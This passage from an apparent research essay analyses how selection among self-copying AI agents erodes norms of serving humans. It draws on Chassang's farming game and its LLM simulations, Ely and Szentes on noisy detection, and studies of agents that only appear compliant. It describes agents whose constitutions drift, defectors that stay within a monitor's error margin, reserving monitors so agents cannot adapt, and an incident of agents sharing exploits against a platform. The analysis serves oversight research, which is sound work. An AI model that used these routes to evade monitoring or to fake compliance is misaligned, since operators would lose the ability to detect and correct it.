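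Unlike mixed groups, teams of exact copies have no grabbing to prevent at first, so any money their members spend on checking each other is wasted. Suppose all teams start with an instruction to audit teammates, which uses 5% of their income, and 1% of teams then lose the instruction. If income buys copies, the teams without audits will make up half of the population after about 90 rounds. If an agent then writes itself a note about grabbing more of the budget, its teammates may have stopped checking. An operator can prevent this by building the audits into the platform and charging every team for them, even when the audits haven't caught anyone recently.

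## Norm enforcement among reproducing AI agents

In Frank's model, policing spreads because a team that stops its members from grabbing earns more and leaves more copies. Agents could also police each other for people's benefit, for example by refusing to work with any agent that cheats its clients, but the group doing the policing may then gain nothing. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies an extreme case in which whatever agents give to humans reduces the number of copies they leave.

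### The farming game

Each agent in Chassang's model runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. In every round, each barley farm meets a random hops farm, and each agent reads the other's constitution, a short list of written principles. They combine their crops into beer only if both agree to trade. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close, and new ones open in their place. Existing agents win the new farms in proportion to what they invested, and each new farm inherits the winner's constitution.

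Beer is therefore a reproductive reward. In the simplest version, where all harvests are equal, a farm that gives away a share $s$ of its beer has a fitness of

$$(1-s) \times \text{the probability that its trade succeeds}$$

Without enforcement, every trade succeeds, so a selfish farm invests twice as much as one that gives away half. If 40 of 100 farms close each round and the population starts with one selfish farm and 99 generous ones, selfish farms would make up half the population in about 15 rounds, ignoring chance.

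A norm of giving to humans is harder to sustain than ordinary cooperation. A hive whose workers restrain themselves raises more bees, so competition between hives helps preserve the restraint. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* argues that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including food taboos and harmful customs, and that competition between groups then selects the norms that help the group. A norm of giving to humans would lose that competition. If a market of generous farms and an equally large market of selfish ones competed for the same new sites, the selfish market would win two out of three. Running many competing teams helps agents police grabbing, but it would make the norm of giving to humans disappear faster.

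The humans in the game give nothing in return for their beer, but real clients pay, and they can pay more for better service, so serving them doesn't always leave an agent with fewer copies. The game best matches cases where clients can't see what they are getting, such as when an agent could skip a security check without anyone noticing, or where the people who benefit aren't clients.

### Rules that enforce other rules

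An obvious remedy is to refuse trade with selfish farms. But a farm that trades with everyone has more partners, so somebody has to enforce the refusal as well. Suppose every farm starts with three rules:

1. Give half of your beer to humans.
2. Refuse to trade with farms that lack rule 1.
3. Refuse to trade with farms that lack rule 2.

A farm that loses rule 3 keeps all its trading partners, because no farm has a rule against lacking it, and it may gain partners that other farms turn away. Selection therefore never removes such farms and sometimes favours them. Once rule 3 is gone, nobody enforces rule 2, and it can disappear in the same way. Nobody then enforces rule 1, and a farm that drops it doubles its investment.

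Chassang's first proposition is that no finite list of such rules can keep a population giving to humans. Each extra rule only adds a step to the unravelling. This is the second-order free rider again, except that the free rider avoids losing trades instead of avoiding the work of policing. The first steps may be slow, because a farm without rule 3 has no advantage as long as all its partners comply. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) describes the same route in a public goods game, where punishers drift into cooperators who don't punish, and defectors then invade the cooperators.

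A population of selfish farms, by contrast, is evolutionarily stable. A newcomer that gives away half its beer invests at most half as much as its neighbours, and one that refuses to trade with selfish farms has almost no partners.

The second proposition concerns a rule that also applies to itself: refuse to trade with any farm that lacks any of these rules, including this one. A farm that drops any rule, even this last one, loses all its trade with the farms that kept the list, so the last rule no longer goes unenforced. Chassang calls farms with the full list altruistic norm enforcers and proves that a population of them is evolutionarily stable.

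Selfish farms can then trade only with each other, so their fitness equals their share of the population. If $u$ is that share, norm enforcers have a fitness of $(1-s)(1-u)$. With $s = 0.5$:

| Selfish farms | Fitness of a norm enforcer | Fitness of a selfish farm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Enforcers who give away half their beer repel any invasion below one third of the population and lose to any larger one. In general, if they give away a fraction $s$, the limit is $(1-s)/(2-s)$, so generosity makes them easier to overthrow. The limit is 47% if they give away 10% of their beer and 9% if they give away 90%.

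### One invasion or a steady trickle

Evolutionary stability means that a population can recover from a single small disturbance, assuming it is so large that luck averages out and that nothing else disturbs it during the recovery. Real populations of agents are finite, and the agents' files keep changing. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) points out that rare mutants opposed by selection always die out in an infinite population but can persist in a finite one, and even take it over completely.

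Stochastic stability is a test for this situation. The theorist keeps the population finite, lets mutations continue forever, and works out what share of the time the population spends in each state. The theorist lets the mutation rate shrink towards zero only after this step. A state that keeps a positive share of the time is stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied this test to games with two stable conventions and found that ongoing mutation usually leaves only one of them common in the long run. In a large population, this is the convention that is safer for a player who doesn't know what the others will do.

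Chassang's third proposition applies the test to norm enforcers and selfish farms. One farm at a time closes, and one new farm opens. Suppose $k$ of $N$ farms are selfish. Losing a selfish farm is more likely than gaining one by a factor of

$$(1-s)\,\frac{N-k}{k}$$

With ten farms and $s = 0.5$, this factor is 4.5 when one farm is selfish, so a lone selfish farm will probably disappear. The factor falls to 1.2 with three selfish farms and 0.75 with four, so selfish farms have the advantage once there are four of them, whereas enforcers need seven. Chance can eliminate either type, but selfish farms need a shorter run of luck to take over.

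Chaining these factors together gives the probability that one mutant's descendants take over the whole population. For a selfish mutant among enforcers ($\varphi_S$) and an enforcer among selfish farms ($\varphi_E$), the probabilities are

$$\varphi_S = \left(\frac{1}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}, \qquad \varphi_E = \left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}$$

In the ten-farm example, a selfish mutant takes over about once in 38 attempts and an enforcer once in 19,683, or 512 times less often. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population is nearly always all one type, and it spends 512 times as long all selfish as all enforcers. The enforcers' long-run share is therefore 1/513, or about 0.2%, even though they can repel any invasion by fewer than a third of the farms.

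Giving less helps, but in a large population it has to be very little:

| Share given to humans | Enforcers' long-run share, 10 farms | Enforcers' long-run share, 100 farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 27% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.2% | practically 0% |

These figures don't show how long the collapse takes. With 100 farms and $s = 0.5$, the probability that a single selfish mutant takes over is about one in 270 million billion. A larger population reduces the enforcers' long-run share but also delays their defeat. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) found something similar in coordination games: in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, how people play depends largely on history. If mutations are rare, a large market of norm enforcers could last as long as anyone cares about. A group of ten, or a market where many agents change at once, lacks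 this protection.

### Enforcers that give way when outnumbered

Norm enforcers do badly as a minority because they refuse most of their potential partners and then give away half of what little beer they make. Chassang's fourth proposition concerns pragmatic norm enforcers, which adjust both habits to how common they are. In one of Chassang's numerical examples, they behave as follows:

| Pragmatic farms' share of the population | Trade with | Give to humans |
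|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | everyone | nothing |
| 50% to 85% | each other only | nothing |
| 85% to 95% | each other only | a share rising from 0% to 50% |
| Above 95% | each other only | 50% |

While they are a minority, pragmatic farms act exactly like selfish ones and so do equally well. Once they are a majority, they can exclude selfish farms with little loss to themselves. They start giving only when exclusion has put them far enough ahead, so their fitness never falls below that of selfish farms. Chassang proves that, if the thresholds are high enough, a population with rare mutations spends at least half its time in the state where every farm is pragmatic and humans get their full share. For $s = 0.5$, giving must not start until pragmatic farms make up two thirds of the population.

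The guarantee of one half covers the worst case, in which pragmatic farms only ever match selfish ones. With ten farms and the thresholds in the table, they do much better:

| | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic norm enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish mutant takes over | 2.6% | 0.15% |
| One enforcer takes over a selfish population | 0.005% | 14% |
| Enforcers' long-run share | 0.2% | 99% |

A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would take over a population of ten agents 10% of the time. The pragmatic mutant does only slightly better, at 14%, because much of its spread depends on luck. But unlike the norm enforcer, it doesn't have to spread for a long stretch while selection works against it.

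Earlier work on human societies suggested that punishers should wait for support. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) modelled groups of 18 people in which punishers first signal, at some loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish, and act only if enough others signal too. The punishers' total loss from punishing one free rider also shrinks as more of them take part. Unconditional punishers usually die out when rare because each has to bear the whole loss alone. When support is lacking, those who wait for it lose only what they gave up to signal, and with modest relatedness within groups they can spread even when rare.

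In that model, punishment makes the average member of the group better off once it is common, but Chassang's farms would all expand faster if none of them gave anything to humans. Boyd and colleagues' work therefore supports holding back enforcement until it can succeed, but it doesn't show that a group would use enforcement to benefit outsiders.

### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also simulated the game with OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna making the decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in every round. The agents also had to choose which seeds to plant. Each farm had five sound colours of seed with different yields, which the agent could learn only by planting them, and rotten seeds yielded nothing. An agent's only memory from one round to the next was its constitution, which could hold at most ten principles, so notes about seeds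 left less room for rules about humans.

After each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would overwrite one principle in its constitution, using only that farm's latest results. The model then revised every constitution, with instructions to keep existing principles and add new observations.

Chassang ran each of four constitutions ten times, and all farms in a run started with the same one. The altruists were instructed to return at least half of their beer to humans. The altruistic enforcers also rejected partners who did not commit to returning at least 40%. The norm enforcers additionally rejected partners that weren't selective about their own partners in the same way. The pragmatic constitution relaxed these restrictions when giving across the population had fallen below 40% in the previous round.

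| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

The order matches the theory, but people care about the amount of beer as well as the share. Norm enforcers produced about 2,750 fewer units than altruistic enforcers and gave humans only 60 more, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.86). Losses from refused trades offset nearly all the gains from the stricter rule. The pragmatic farms refused just as many trades as the norm enforcers but gave humans about 25% more beer (p ≈ 0.05 against each of the other two kinds of enforcer).

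None of the constitutions stopped the decline. Under the first three, farms gave humans only about 6% of their beer in the last 20 rounds. The pragmatic farms gave a larger share than the other enforcers throughout, but their share fell too. Few constitutions became openly selfish, but their commitments to humans weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about growth and seeds. Late in the runs, agents were still refusing partners even though there was little generosity left to protect.

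Other models gave similar results. With the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the four constitutions produced shares of 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%. In a single run with gpt-5-mini, the shares were 16%, 22%, 30% and 42%. When Chassang changed how that model's principles were overwritten, the norm enforcers (26%) fell behind the altruistic enforcers (28.5%), but the pragmatic farms still did best.

The decline in giving is harder to explain. Chassang sees the third proposition as part of the explanation, but that result describes rare mutants that take over one at a time, which would almost never happen with 100 farms. Mutation in the simulation was also frequent. If each of the ten slots in a constitution was equally likely to be overwritten, a given rule had a 2.5% chance of being lost each round. After 100 rounds, only about 8% of lineages would still have their original rule about giving, even if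 selfish farms had no advantage. The model may sometimes have written a similar rule again, and the general revision may have weakened other rules.

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues had a neutral version that separated selection from rewriting. All four of Chassang's treatments used selection, so they can't show how much selection contributed to the decline in giving. A version that handed out new farms at random would show this. If giving fell almost as fast in that version, operators should worry less about selfish competitors and more about how agents edit their own files. An operator could then achieve much of what enforcement is meant to achieve by keeping the rule about humans in a part of the constitution that agents can't change, as Conway Research does in Automaton.

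The differences between constitutions also have two possible explanations. Enforcement may have deprived selfish farms of trade, as the theory predicts. But the enforcers' constitutions also mentioned giving to humans more than once, so an agent that lost the first rule still had a reminder in the third. Chassang could test this by giving altruists several differently worded copies of the same rule.

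### Visible rules, necessary partners and equal mutation rates

Chassang considers the model's strongest assumption to be that agents can see each other's constitutions. Agents refuse selfish partners because they can read that those partners are selfish, but even an honest summary of a constitution doesn't show whether an agent will follow it once the beer is made. Agents could instead judge partners by their past choices, but then some traits can stay hidden.

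Exclusion also works only if agents need each other. Barley farmers can't brew without hops, so a farm that nobody trades with gets no beer. If an excluded farm could instead make a fraction $v$ of the normal amount alone, a rare selfish farm would have a fitness of at least $v$, compared with $1-s$ for the enforcers, and exclusion would fail whenever $v$ was greater than $1-s$. For example, if enforcers give away half, exclusion fails when a selfish agent can make more than half the normal amount alone. Chassang makes the same point about whole economies, arguing that enforcement by the population can't succeed if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated. It doesn't matter much if most agents rent their models from a few companies, as long as the agents themselves remain separate and need to trade.

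The model also assumes that selfish farms turn into enforcers as often as enforcers turn selfish. Chassang calls this optimistic, because there are many ways to weaken a sentence about helping humans and few ways to rediscover it once it is gone. García and Traulsen showed that, when mutations are rare, one can correct for unequal rates by multiplying the ratio of time spent in the two states by the ratio of the mutation rates.

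With ten norm enforcers that give away half, the two types would be equally common in the long run only if selfish farms became enforcers 512 times as often as enforcers became selfish. If pragmatic enforcers lost their rules ten times as often as selfish farms acquired them, their long-run share would fall only from 99% to 90%. At a ratio of 100, it would fall to 49%, below the half that the proposition guarantees. A ratio of about 100 doesn't seem far-fetched for a specific rule with three thresholds.

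García and Traulsen also tested mutations that change only one part of a strategy at a time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they wrote each strategy as three binary digits, which set the first move, the response to cooperation, and the response to defection. Under the standard assumption that any strategy can mutate into any other, tit-for-tat does well in a wide range of conditions. When only one digit could change at a time, unconditional defection overtook tit-for-tat under much weaker selection. Chassang's own check with a third type, farms that give but don't enforce, was more encouraging. With 30 farms, pragmatic enforcement remained much more robust than the other kinds, though mutation there was still as likely to restore a rule as to remove it.

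Mutation rates can also depend on how well agents are doing. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) considers a game with two stable conventions, one that gives everyone a payoff of 8 and one that gives everyone 6. If players experiment equally often under both, the population ends up at the convention with the payoff of 6. But players who already get the maximum have little reason to experiment, and if experiments are sufficiently rarer under the better convention, the population ends up there instead. The paper proves that suitably chosen mutation rates can support any long-run outcome that was possible without mutation. Stochastic stability therefore predicts little about AI agents until someone measures how often their rules change and in which direction.

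In the farming simulation, the rates at which rules disappeared or came back probably depended on results, because the model that rewrote a principle had access to the farm's beer output and the number of new farms it had won. An enforcer surrounded by selfish farms would have a series of failed trades, giving the model a good reason to rewrite its rule about partners, while a selfish farm's results in the same market would give no such reason. An operator could measure this bias directly by running only the rewriting step many times on copies of both constitutions, paired with good and bad results, and counting how often each rule disappears or comes back.

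Chassang describes the game as an abstraction about a distant future but finds some of its elements in the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked a platform that hosts AI models. The agents shared exploits on an improvised message board, and their goals drifted as they read it. A later agent accepted an earlier one's mistaken account of how their task would be scored. The agents imitated each other, but the reports don't suggest that they made full copies of themselves.

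### Whether a pragmatic enforcer is still aligned

A pragmatic farm in a selfish market gives humans nothing. Withholding this benefit raises the farm's own share of copies, so it meets the definition of a defector while it is outnumbered. With the thresholds in Chassang's example, humans would get nothing even if 80% of the farms in the market were pragmatic.

The case for calling the pragmatic rule aligned rests on its long-run results. Norm enforcers are generous in every situation, but in a market of ten they are present only 0.2% of the time, so humans receive about 0.1% of what the farms could produce. Pragmatic farms are present 99% of the time, and humans receive nearly half of what the farms could produce. Chassang treats alignment as a property of the population rather than of the individual agent, and by that standard the pragmatic rule is clearly better.

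But an enforcer may not have to stop giving in order to survive. Suppose a farm always gives the same share to humans, and adjusts only its trading. It refuses selfish partners when its own type makes up at least half of the market, and trades with everyone otherwise. For ten farms, Chassang's method then gives these long-run shares:

| Share always given to humans | Enforcers that always refuse selfish partners | Enforcers that refuse them only as a majority |
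|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 84% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 20% |

Norm enforcers are weak mostly because they refuse to trade when they are outnumbered. In large markets, enforcers that are flexible only about trade still come out ahead in the long run if they give less than half. Chassang's experimental constitution was closer to this version than to the one in the proposition, because it told agents to give 30% even when their partner made no commitment to humans. The experiment therefore did not test agents that stop giving altogether.

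Over the long run, humans would get about 25% of output from flexible farms that always give 30%, compared with nearly 50% from fully pragmatic ones. The higher figure assumes that pragmatic farms keep their rule about giving while it isn't in use. In a selfish market, a pragmatic farm that loses this rule behaves exactly as it did before, so selection doesn't preserve the rule. The loss would matter only when pragmatic farms became common again, and by then most of the farms thought to be pragmatic might no longer have the rule.

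People outside the market would have the same difficulty. They can check at any moment whether an agent that promises to give 30% in bad times is doing so, but an agent that gives nothing and promises to start when enough others do behaves just like a selfish one until then. The conditional agent also needs an accurate count of its own kind. If a faulty or manipulated report made pragmatic farms look rare, they would all stop giving at once, even if every farm in the market was pragmatic.

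## Enforcement with imperfect detection

Chassang's farms can refuse selfish partners only because they can read each other's constitutions. Most enforcers will have to judge agents by their results, which are noisy because even a good agent sometimes does badly. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models the effect of this noise in a population of machines that build copies of themselves. Market prices can limit the spread of greedy machines if buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves. But if buyers' information is even slightly noisy, the only stable outcome is that machines build only machines and people get nothing.

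### Machines that build machines

In the model, a machine uses electricity to produce output. Its software contains a number $h$. The first $h$ units of output become new machines that run the same software, and the rest becomes goods for people. Each machine lasts one round, so the number of machines stays constant if they all have $h = 1$ and build exactly one replacement. A machine with a higher $h$ is a defector, because it makes extra copies of itself at people's expense.

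Competing firms buy the machines, decide how much electricity to give them and sell what they produce. People can therefore unplug any machine, although they can't change its software.

Suppose, for illustration, that this economy has 100 units of electricity per round, and that a machine that receives $e$ units produces $4e/(1+e)$ units of output. Consumption is highest with 100 machines. Each receives one unit of electricity and produces two units of output: one new machine and one consumption good. If a machine, a unit of electricity and a consumption good each cost one dollar, a firm spends and earns two dollars per machine, so it breaks even.

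### Prices as the police

Suppose a copying error produces a machine with $h = 1.1$, and everyone can see this. Buyers can refuse to pay anything for such machines. A firm that ran one would spend a dollar on electricity and have only 90 cents' worth of consumption goods to sell, plus 1.1 machines that nobody wants. It would lose 10 cents, so it leaves the machine unplugged, and the machine builds no copies. The same happens if $h$ is only 1.001, because the firm would still lose a tenth of a cent, so even a tiny deviation stops a machine from reproducing.

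Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If greedy machines also sold for a dollar, a firm that ran one would earn 90 cents from goods and $1.10 from machines. The firm would break even, so it would have no reason to unplug the machine, and greedy machines would spread. Ely and Szentes show that both sets of prices are consistent with a competitive market, but the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable only if greedy machines sell for less than others.

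If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and receives the same electricity. A machine with $h = 1.1$ then leaves 1.1 copies per round while the others leave one, so its copies take over the population.

### Why a little noise is enough

Between these extremes, buyers see a signal before they buy a machine. The signal is the number of machines that machine's maker built, plus a random error of at most $a$ in either direction. Honest machines build exactly one, so their signals lie between $1-a$ and $1+a$. Buyers expect all machines to be honest, so they attribute any signal in this range to measurement error and pay the full price.

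Ely and Szentes then assume the worst case for a greedy machine: whenever its signal exceeds $1+a$, all its copies are lost. The machine escapes detection if its error is at most $1+a-h$. If $G$ gives the probability that the error is no larger than a given value, the machine leaves on average at least

$$h \times G(1+a-h)$$

copies. An honest machine leaves exactly one. To see whether a slightly greedier machine leaves more, Ely and Szentes differentiate with respect to $h$, which gives the paper's Equation 9:

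$$G(1+a-h) - h\,g(1+a-h)$$

Here $g$ is the probability density of the error, which measures how likely errors of about a given size are. The first term is the gain from building more copies, and the second is the loss from more frequent detection. As $h$ approaches 1, the first term approaches 1 and the second approaches $g(a)$, the density at the edge of the error's range. Errors beyond the edge never happen, so if the density has no jumps, it is zero at the edge. The whole expression therefore approaches 1, and a small enough increase in greed is always advantageous.

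For a numerical illustration (again not from the paper), let the largest error be 0.1. Let small errors be the most common, with the density falling in a straight line to zero at the edges:

| Copies built ($h$) | Chance of detection | Copies left on average | Equation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0% | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.0009 | 0.90 |
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.0037 | 0.50 |
| 1.010 | 0.5% | 1.0050 | −0.02 |
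| 1.020 | 2% | 0.9996 | −1.06 |
| 1.050 | 12.5% | 0.9188 | −4.38 |

A machine that builds 5% too many copies loses heavily. But reducing the excess from 1% to 0.1% makes the gain only ten times smaller while making detection a hundred times less likely. More accurate signals narrow the range of deviations that benefit the machine, but they don't eliminate it.

Greedy machines can therefore always invade the efficient economy, and the economy cannot settle at a point where people lose only a little. A population stays constant only if each machine is replaced exactly once. Machines built to make more than one copy will make just one only when they have so little electricity that one copy takes their whole output. In the example, this happens when 300 machines share the 100 units of electricity, which leaves nothing for people.

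This outcome is stable because a machine that reserved some output for people would leave less than one copy, and even an original machine with $h = 1$ would only replace itself. The proof compares resting points, so it doesn't show how long the economy would take to move between them.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets lead to efficient outcomes. Prices normally lead selfish firms to serve consumers, but here prices can't reflect whether a machine is honest or slightly greedy.

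### When small deviations would not pay

The proof depends on the penalty shrinking faster than the gain as deviations get smaller, which isn't true of every kind of noise. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the density would drop suddenly at the edge instead of fading to zero. A machine that built 1.001 copies would then have a 0.5% chance of detection, five times its gain, and would end up worse off if detection destroyed its copies. If errors instead followed a bell curve, an honest machine could produce any signal, so buyers in the model would never penalise anyone.

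A stricter enforcer could also punish signals that honest machines sometimes produce. In the illustration, suppose an operator destroyed a machine's copies whenever its signal exceeded 1.09 instead of 1.10. Honest machines would lose 0.5% of their copies by mistake, but every kind of greedy machine would now grow more slowly than honest ones. An operator can commit to this rule, but no buyer in the model would follow it, because a high signal is almost certainly an error as long as nearly all machines are honest.

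*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the work on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also objected that people in the model can only destroy the mutants they detect, and suggested that richer contracts might work better. The post further suggested that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Higher costs would limit the number of machines, but a greedy machine only has to outgrow its rivals, which would face the same costs.

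A model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, shows imperfect detection working. Each AI instance either serves people, which costs it a fraction $c$ of its normal number of copies, or spends everything on reproduction. People try to reward the instances that served them. They reward an instance that did with probability $s$, and one that didn't with probability $1-s$. If the reward is worth a fraction $B$ of the normal number of copies, serving people pays when

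$$(2s-1)\,B > c$$

With a cost of 10% and a reward of 20%, people need to be right in more than 75% of cases. A lineage that serves people slightly less often reduces its costs and rewards in the same proportion, so even a tiny reduction in service is a net loss. Some service can survive without such rewards if people help instances recover from failures that hit a whole lineage at once. If such failures happen in 2% of rounds and a lineage can't recover without help, people need to be right in about 86% of cases.

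The models differ in what counts as a small deviation. Lo and Zhao's formula covers an agent that skips, for example, one job in a thousand. Each skipped job is a complete offence, which a check can find as easily as any other. Ely and Szentes' formula covers an agent that does every job slightly worse and may never produce a result that looks wrong. Random checks with proportionate rewards should therefore work better against rare but clear offences than against a slight decline in quality.

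An operator who can't detect every deviation can still limit the damage by keeping the standard of comparison fixed. Suppose an operator keeps 100 machines running, removes any surplus at random, and always judges them by the original standard of one copy. In the illustration, selection then stops at about 1.01 copies, where growth is fastest, and people lose about 1% of their goods. If the operator instead compares each machine with the current average, 1.01 becomes the new standard, and selection favors the next small increase in the same way.

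### Large mutations and random drift

Ely and Szentes's result also depends on mutations being arbitrarily small. In the illustration, only machines that build fewer than about 1.02 copies can invade. If the smallest possible change to the software added more than that, the efficient economy would be safe from invasion.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, argues that when AI systems design their own successors, those successors could have little in common with their parents after a single generation. Changes that large may be easier to notice, but Harris also finds that evolution will favour deception as well as capability if people decide which systems get computing resources and deceiving them brings extra resources. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of relying on human judgement, which would remove the reward for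 persuading a judge. But the signal in Ely and Szentes' model is already an objective count, and selection still favours machines that stay within its margin of error.

In a finite population, drift may outweigh the smallest advantages. *Drift* is random change in how common variants are, caused by luck in who reproduces. *Diversity and metabolic energy in bacteria* gives a rule of thumb: selection acts only on advantages larger than about one divided by the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that reproduce. The best greedy machine in the illustration has an advantage of about 0.5%, so selection would favour it only in a population of more than about 200. If measurement were ten times more accurate, the best advantage would fall to about 0.005%, and the population would have to exceed about 20,000.

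Selection on such small advantages is also slow:

| Largest measurement error | Best advantage per round | Rounds for one machine in a million to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | about 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | about 276,000 |

If a round lasts a day, these times are about 8 and 760 years. Better measurement can therefore be very valuable even though it never makes the efficient economy stable.

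But drift doesn't favour honesty. Below the threshold, a greedy variant spreads by luck about as often as a harmless one, so the population would still get worse if copying errors made machines greedier more often than less greedy. Above the threshold, a new variant's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage, according to *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks*. That is only 1% for the best machine in the illustration, but recurring errors give it many chances.

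### Checking files and lineages

An operator can often inspect more than output. If copies should be identical, comparing their files with the original reveals any change, so small deviations are as likely to be detected as large ones. In the illustration, no greedy machine has an advantage of more than 0.5%. Checking a random 1% of copies each round and deleting any altered ones would therefore more than cancel the advantage, if the checker is honest.

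Comparing files is less useful when agents are supposed to learn, because their files then change for good reasons too. Someone has to judge which changes matter, and errors in those judgments make detection noisy again. Ely and Szentes doubt that reading the code would solve this, since people may be unable to predict a machine's choices even with full access to it. Comparing only files that should never change, such as Automaton's constitution, would miss any deviation stored elsewhere.

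Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single signal, but an operator with records of descent could average the signals of a whole lineage. If the errors are independent, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of machines. In the illustration, a 1% excess would stand out by three standard deviations (a measure of typical error) in a lineage of 150 machines, and a 0.1% excess in a lineage of 15,000. A greedy lineage therefore becomes easier to detect as it grows. If the operator then removes the whole lineage, all its gains are lost, whereas in the original model only the detected machine's copies are lost.

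This method doesn't average out an error that affects a whole lineage in the same way, such as a miscalibrated meter. At a threshold of three standard deviations, about one honest lineage in 740 would also fail each test by chance, so an operator who tested 1,000 lineages every week would wrongly remove one or two each time. Investigating a lineage that fails would be safer than removing it automatically.

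### The defectors that remain

Enforcement affects which defectors are common as well as how many there are. In the illustration, the machines that build the most extra copies would spread fastest without enforcement. Enforcement eliminates machines that build 5% too many copies, but those that build 1% too many still become more common. Honeybees are a biological example. Besides the Cape honeybee, *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes rare lineages whose workers lay eggs that probably escape policing.

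If the least detectable defectors also do the least harm, as in Ely and Szentes' model, this selection partly helps people. The more serious danger comes from variants that are harmful but look good. Lo and Zhao compare agents that genuinely comply with agents that are openly selfish and agents that only appear to comply. In their example, compliance costs 10% of an agent's copies and appearing to comply costs 15%. The evaluator misjudges 10% of the compliant and openly selfish agents, and an agent judged selfish loses part of its offspring:

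| Offspring lost by an agent judged selfish | Openly selfish | Genuinely compliant | Only appears compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 |

The figures are growth rates relative to an agent with no overhead or penalties. If the penalty is weak, open selfishness is still an advantage. A very strong penalty also hurts compliant agents, because the evaluator sometimes misjudges them, and selection then favours agents that only appear compliant. Selection favours genuinely compliant agents only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. But if the evaluator misjudged 5% of agents instead of 10%, no penalty would be too strong. Strict enforcement therefore needs accurate evaluation, including when an operator accepts some false alarms to catch small deviations.

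In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) found something similar in populations of simulated models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores are more likely to reproduce. When scores and true values were unrelated, beliefs that were harmful but scored well made up about 25% of the available beliefs and 35% of those in the population by the end. When scores matched true values perfectly, these beliefs disappeared. Harsher selection with the same test barely changed the final share, though the population reached it sooner. Deception fell significantly without a loss of test performance only when Eicher combined better evaluators with changing tests and a supply of new variants.

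A fall in detected offences can therefore mean either that agents have become more honest or that the remaining defectors are harder to detect. To tell these apart, an operator needs a measure that hasn't already influenced which agents get copied. Chassang proposes something similar, by analogy with the antibiotics that doctors reserve for when other treatments fail. Developers could keep some of their monitoring models out of general circulation, so that other agents have no chance to adapt to them. These models would lose some of their value each time an operator used them to decide which agents to remove, because the agents that passed would supply the next generation.

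## When enforcers profit from enforcement

An operator who can't check every agent might pay other agents to do it. If enforcers can spend that pay on copies of themselves, it is a reproductive reward too, and selection favours whatever earns the most from enforcement. Policing is exploitable when it raises the enforcer's own share of copies without raising the group's output. (Honest policing can also leave an enforcer better off, but only through the extra output it makes possible.)

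Enforcers can exploit their position in four ways:

- They can defect themselves. An agent that stops others from overdrawing a shared budget finds more left to overdraw.
- They can accuse honest agents, for example to collect a reward for each conviction.
- They can let defectors survive, because an enforcer that earns a bounty on defectors loses its income when there are none left.
- They can enforce a rule only against agents that compete with their own lineage.

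A false accusation removes a productive agent without benefiting the group, but an enforcer that cheats may still do more good than harm if it prevents enough cheating by others. By the definition above, such an enforcer's policing is exploitable only if the group produces no more with the policing than without it.

### Cheats who punish cheats

In 2008 the biologists Omar Tonsi Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson modelled "selfish punishers", which exploit altruists but punish other selfish individuals. According to Binghamton University, the idea came from a study in which the people most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish cheats. Punishing other cheats makes sense for a selfish punisher because each one it deters leaves it more altruists to exploit.

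Selfish punishers do well in the model while they are rare, since they mostly meet altruists. As they become common, they increasingly punish each other, so they stop spreading and altruists survive alongside them. Eldakar and Wilson see this as a division of labour in which altruists let the punishers exploit them in return for policing.

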